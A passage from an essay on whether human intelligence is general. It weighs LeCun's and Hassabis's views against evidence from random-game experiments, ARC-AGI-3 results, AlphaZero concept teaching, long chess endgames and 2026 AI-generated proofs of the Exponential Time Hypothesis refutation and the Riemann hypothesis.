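- **Should engineers try to build one system that learns many kinds of task, or many systems that each learn a few?** LeCun and his co-authors connect their answer to their view of human intelligence, but the two can come apart. A company might find that specialists fold proteins more cheaply even if people turned out to be as adaptable as Hassabis believes.

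## What each side would have to show

To test whether there are useful tasks that people could never learn, researchers can study what happens when people try to learn from AI systems, which now do many things that people can't. Without such examples, the question would be hard to test, because nobody can search for a task they can't conceive of, and nobody can check every computable task.

LeCun and Hassabis need different amounts of evidence. One demonstrated blind spot would refute the claim that people can learn anything, but LeCun would have to demonstrate many, across many subjects, to show that people are highly specialised.

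### Conditions for a demonstrated blind spot

A convincing example would have to meet four conditions:

1. The task has a short description.
2. Some physical learner masters it with about as much data as people get.
3. People fail at it despite tools, teaching and time.
4. Nobody can explain the solution to them.

The task needs a short description because otherwise almost any function of a million nerve fibres would qualify, and no physical system can compute those.

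Another learner has to succeed because some tasks with short descriptions are hard for everyone. A good encryption program takes up a page or two of code, but its output looks like coin flips to anyone without the key. People can't learn to predict it, and as far as anyone knows, machines can't either. The amount of data also matters, because a person with as much practice at Dota 2 as OpenAI Five had might also play very well. Data is hard to compare fairly, since people start a new task with a whole childhood of experience, while a language model has already been trained on a large part of the internet. The best available method is probably to count only the information each learner gets about the new task, and to repeat the comparison with several kinds of machine.

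The learner's success also has to be real. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. The magazine mentions the cautionary tale of Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, but he was watching his questioners, who relaxed slightly when he reached the right number. A machine's correct answers would be just as misleading if its training data had included them.

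Without the condition about tools, teaching and time, radio waves would have counted as a permanent blind spot in 1700. The scrambled optic nerve would count as one too, although a computer could probably unscramble it. But the tools need a limit, because people who could ask the successful machine for every answer would never fail. A reasonable rule would let people use the machine as a teacher, then require them to handle new cases with only pencil, paper and ordinary software.

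Finally, the condition about explanation excludes tasks that people understand but can't perform, such as multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers in a second. It also requires that an explanation exist. If a machine gets its answers from billions of finely adjusted numbers that no other system can summarise, people aren't missing an insight that another system has.

Researchers could test for cognitive closure by having the machine write a short account of how it does the task, in a language that both people and other machines can read. They would then give the account to people and to a machine with a different design. If the second machine got much better at the task and people never did, however long they studied the account, that would be good evidence of cognitive closure.

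### What defenders of generality owe

Nobody can prove that people have no blind spots, but defenders of generality can fairly be asked for two kinds of evidence.

Defenders of human generality could show that people learn well on tasks that nobody chose to suit them. Human designers tend to keep the puzzles they find interesting and discard those they find dull or hopeless. A computer could instead generate short programs at random and turn each one into a task. Any programming language would favour some learners, so it would be best to use several, choose them before anyone tries the tasks, and keep every task generated.

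If people learned these tasks about as well as the best machines with the same data, LeCun would have to explain why a specialised brain does well on tasks that nobody chose to suit it. If people did far worse, the result would support him, as long as they had really tried. Keeping people motivated may be hard, since many gave up on the video game without familiar cues, and random tasks could be even more tedious.

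The other kind of evidence is that the stock of results people can't understand doesn't keep growing. If Deutsch is right about explanatory universality, people should be able to understand what machines discover. But results that experts haven't had time to study shouldn't be counted as results they can't understand. If machines produce 400 important results a year and experts have time to study 100, the unread pile grows by 300 a year even if every result is understandable.

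A fair test would be to pick perhaps 20 results at random and pay a few experts to spend several years on each. The outcome would support Hassabis if the experts could explain nearly all of the results and use the ideas on new problems, and LeCun if they still could not explain half of them while machines of different designs went on using them.

### People and a simple program on random games

The closest thing to a test on untuned tasks is *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), in which Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave 20 people and a simple learning program the same seven kinds of computer-generated game. They based the games on a simplified version of the Legg and Hutter measure.

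Each game had three to nine randomly connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the cells in a random sequence that they repeated, and left rewards and penalties behind them. Players could see everything but had to work out which character was which. They had 20 moves in the smallest game and 80 in the largest. The researchers used neutral symbols, because something like a skull and crossbones would have given Evil away.

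Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and moving at random would earn 0 on average. People averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51). The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation.

At face value, this result favours LeCun. The people were researchers, teaching staff and PhD students, and they did no better than Q-learning, a basic program, on games that nobody had picked to suit them. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude instead that the test wasn't general enough, because they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent. LeCun could object that they are rejecting the test for giving the wrong answer. But they also have an independent reason to fault it, because Good and Evil never react to the player and so the games leave no room for rich interaction. They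 want future tests to give more weight to building up knowledge and to social abilities. People are good at both, so that change could bring back the bias the test was meant to avoid.

The program had an advantage because the researchers chose its two settings by testing each of 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps. That is four billion steps in total, while each person had 350 moves. The advantage was smaller than it sounds, because picking one of 400 combinations gives the program less than nine bits of information. A more serious problem is that the paper gives no score for a perfect player, so it's hard to tell whether the people and the program both played well or both played badly.

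People's rewards fell less consistently than the program's as patterns became more complicated (correlations of −0.26 and −0.44). This could mean that people learn more flexibly, but they could carry experience from one game to the next and the program could not. Longer games with more complicated patterns would be a better test. If people pulled ahead as the patterns got harder, Hassabis would have the kind of evidence he needs. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspect that longer games might instead favour the program, because it needs a lot of practice. That result would help LeCun.

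### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's ARC tests, took almost the opposite approach with ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. The test consists of 135 small games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public tried them in San Francisco. They earned more than $100 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and had one attempt at each game.

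When ARC Prize calls the test "100% solvable by humans", it means that at least two people solved each game, not that everyone could solve all of them. In the 25 games with published results, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. People attempted about nine games in a session, which left about ten minutes for each, so many of those who failed may just have run out of time.

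AI models went from almost complete failure to perfect scores within the year. GPT-5.5 scored below 1 per cent in the spring, as the blogger ddxgz reported in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 99.95% |
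| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 100.00% |

The score depends on how few actions a player needs, compared with the median person who completed the same level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one version of GPT-6 beat this median on 96 per cent of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. The median also leaves out people who failed the level, which makes the human standard tougher. For example, only two of 12 players finished one of the published games, so the standard for its last level comes from those two.

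The result also depends on the model's memory. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent when it kept only its own written notes from one move to the next, and up to 99.9 per cent when it also kept its hidden reasoning. People could remember their own reasoning, so the higher score is probably the fairer comparison.

In the spring, a defender of human generality could have cited the gap between human and machine scores on ARC Prize's games as evidence that people learn unfamiliar things far better than machines do. Machines now succeed at the games too, so that argument no longer works. But their success doesn't show that there are kinds of problems people can't learn to solve, because ARC Prize dropped or revised any game that was too hard for people. For the same reason, people's success in the remaining games is weak evidence that they are general.

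The games that ARC Prize dropped would be more informative. If GPT-6 quickly learned one that people still couldn't solve after a week with a teacher, that game would meet the first three conditions for a blind spot. Whether it met the fourth would depend on the explanation. In the existing games, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", and ARC Prize's staff could work out what it meant.

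### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), by Lisa Schut and colleagues, including Hassabis, comes closer to testing whether people can learn a machine's ideas. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and looked for patterns of activity in its neural network that distinguished its chosen moves from worse alternatives. They treated these patterns as possible concepts.

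The researchers kept a concept only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, which suggested that it was new to people. The concept also had to be teachable. To test this, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it then played more like the finished program.

Four top grandmasters first looked for the best moves in positions of this kind. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

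If the weaker program had learned from the examples and the grandmasters hadn't, LeCun would have had an early candidate for a human blind spot. The grandmasters did improve, which supports Hassabis, but only modestly. The study had four players and no comparison group, so they may have improved through practice or because the new positions were easier. The study also excluded concepts that the weaker program couldn't learn, which may be the ones people would find hardest too. Chess is also especially likely to contain ideas that people can learn, because people invented it.

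### Endgames of 500 moves

Chess endgames are a harder case for defenders of generality. With only a few pieces on the board, a computer can start from every possible checkmate and work backwards to find the result of every position. A supercomputer at Moscow State University did this for seven pieces in 2012 and found forced wins that take more than 500 moves. Like Stiller's six-piece endings, these wins baffle even strong players.

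These endings seem to meet several of the conditions. The rules of chess fit on a page, people can't play the endings well, and nobody has explained them. But the computer didn't learn them in the sense the second condition requires. It went through more than 400 trillion positions, which would take a person about 13 million years at one a second. There may also be no explanation to find, because the moves might work for thousands of unconnected reasons. In that case the computer has a list of answers but no insight that people lack.

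People haven't tried very hard, either. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson challenged the American grandmaster Walter Browne to win with a king and queen against a king and rook, with a computer defending perfectly. Books described this ending as a fairly routine win. Browne could have won in 31 moves, but after 45 he saw that he wouldn't win within the 50 the rules allowed. He studied the ending, tried again from a different position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

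Nobody has a comparable reason to study a 500-move ending, since the same 50-move rule would usually make it a draw. To test whether people could learn one, researchers could pay grandmasters to study a million solved positions for a year and train a neural network on the same positions. Both would then play endings they hadn't seen, without access to the full list of answers.

If the network won and could pass its method to a different network in a short message, but the grandmasters still couldn't follow it, LeCun would have a very strong example. If someone found a few principles that a player could follow through the 500 moves, the example would support Hassabis. If both the network and the grandmasters failed, the endings would turn out to be hard for every learner.

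### Human understanding of AI proofs

AI systems produced so much new mathematics in the autumn of 2026 that mathematicians now face the question of absorption in practice. The quickest success so far concerns the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a 1999 conjecture that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all be true at once. In late October OpenAI published an AI proof that the hypothesis is false.

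The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote about the proof that same week in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler versions, with a slower algorithm but a clearer argument. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They wrote that the main ideas were theirs, but they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and try out approaches. Siggy, a blogger with a physics PhD, outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

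People had failed to find this result for 27 years, but some of them could explain it within days, as Hassabis would predict. This is only one case, though, and experts start with the results that look easiest to understand. LeCun could also say that people were always likely to understand a short argument about a problem they had posed themselves.

Other results are piling up much faster than people can read them. Earlier in October OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls this "industrial pollution" of mathematics and argues that people won't have enough attention to separate signal from noise. That may well be right, but a shortage of attention isn't a cognitive limit. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) argues that if understanding is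 part of doing mathematics, people can do it only as fast as they can understand it, however good AI becomes.

Some authors may not understand even their own papers. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools let people produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The previous two conferences had about 800 submissions each, and STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665. An author must now explain each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes, and under the *Author Video Instructions* reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

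A bad video would show that the author hadn't understood the paper, but other people might still be able to. Someone who generated a proof over a weekend may never have tried to follow it. A better test would be to give specialists a random sample of the badly explained papers. If they still couldn't follow them after months of work, the authors' laziness would no longer be a good explanation for the bad videos.

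The best current candidate for a result beyond human understanding is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking language. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They look forward to work that will "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

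Experts said openly that they couldn't follow the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke, gave the real figure as 60,000, and bet that most of those pages were unnecessary.

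He seems to have been right. McBurnett reports that within ten days a team at Anthropic, working with Claude, had cut the code to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page explanation that AI systems had written under his direction, then a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Another mathematician produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it does not yet verify. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof to hundreds of people in Cambridge, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes.

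These are signs of rapid progress, but people can read a proof without understanding it. An AI-written explanation may also describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises research that found such a mismatch between the written and Lean versions of another AI proof. A better test of understanding would be to plant mistakes in the argument and see whether readers can find them, or to ask readers which steps would fail if the theorem were slightly different.

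In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand. The Lean code isn't yet a proof by that definition. Whether to call it one is partly a choice of words, like calling a brain "general", and that choice doesn't settle if people will come to understand why the theorem is true.

It is much too early to call the Riemann proof a blind spot. The written version is too long for anyone to have read in the first two weeks, and Torres reports that the argument draws on much of the number theory of the past 50 years, which few people know well. Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. It is also unclear whether Claude understands the proof as a whole or found it by combining many pieces that no human or machine has yet understood together.

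If number theorists are teaching the main ideas to graduate students in ten years, the proof will be a striking example of people learning something they couldn't find by themselves. LeCun would have a much better case if, by then, several AI systems were using those ideas to prove new theorems and could teach them to one another, while the best number theorists still couldn't explain why the ideas worked. Machines may already be able to build on the proof. McBurnett reports that the company Axiom extended the method to a more general form of the hypothesis within ten days of the proof's release, although Axiom's result still depends on three published theorems.
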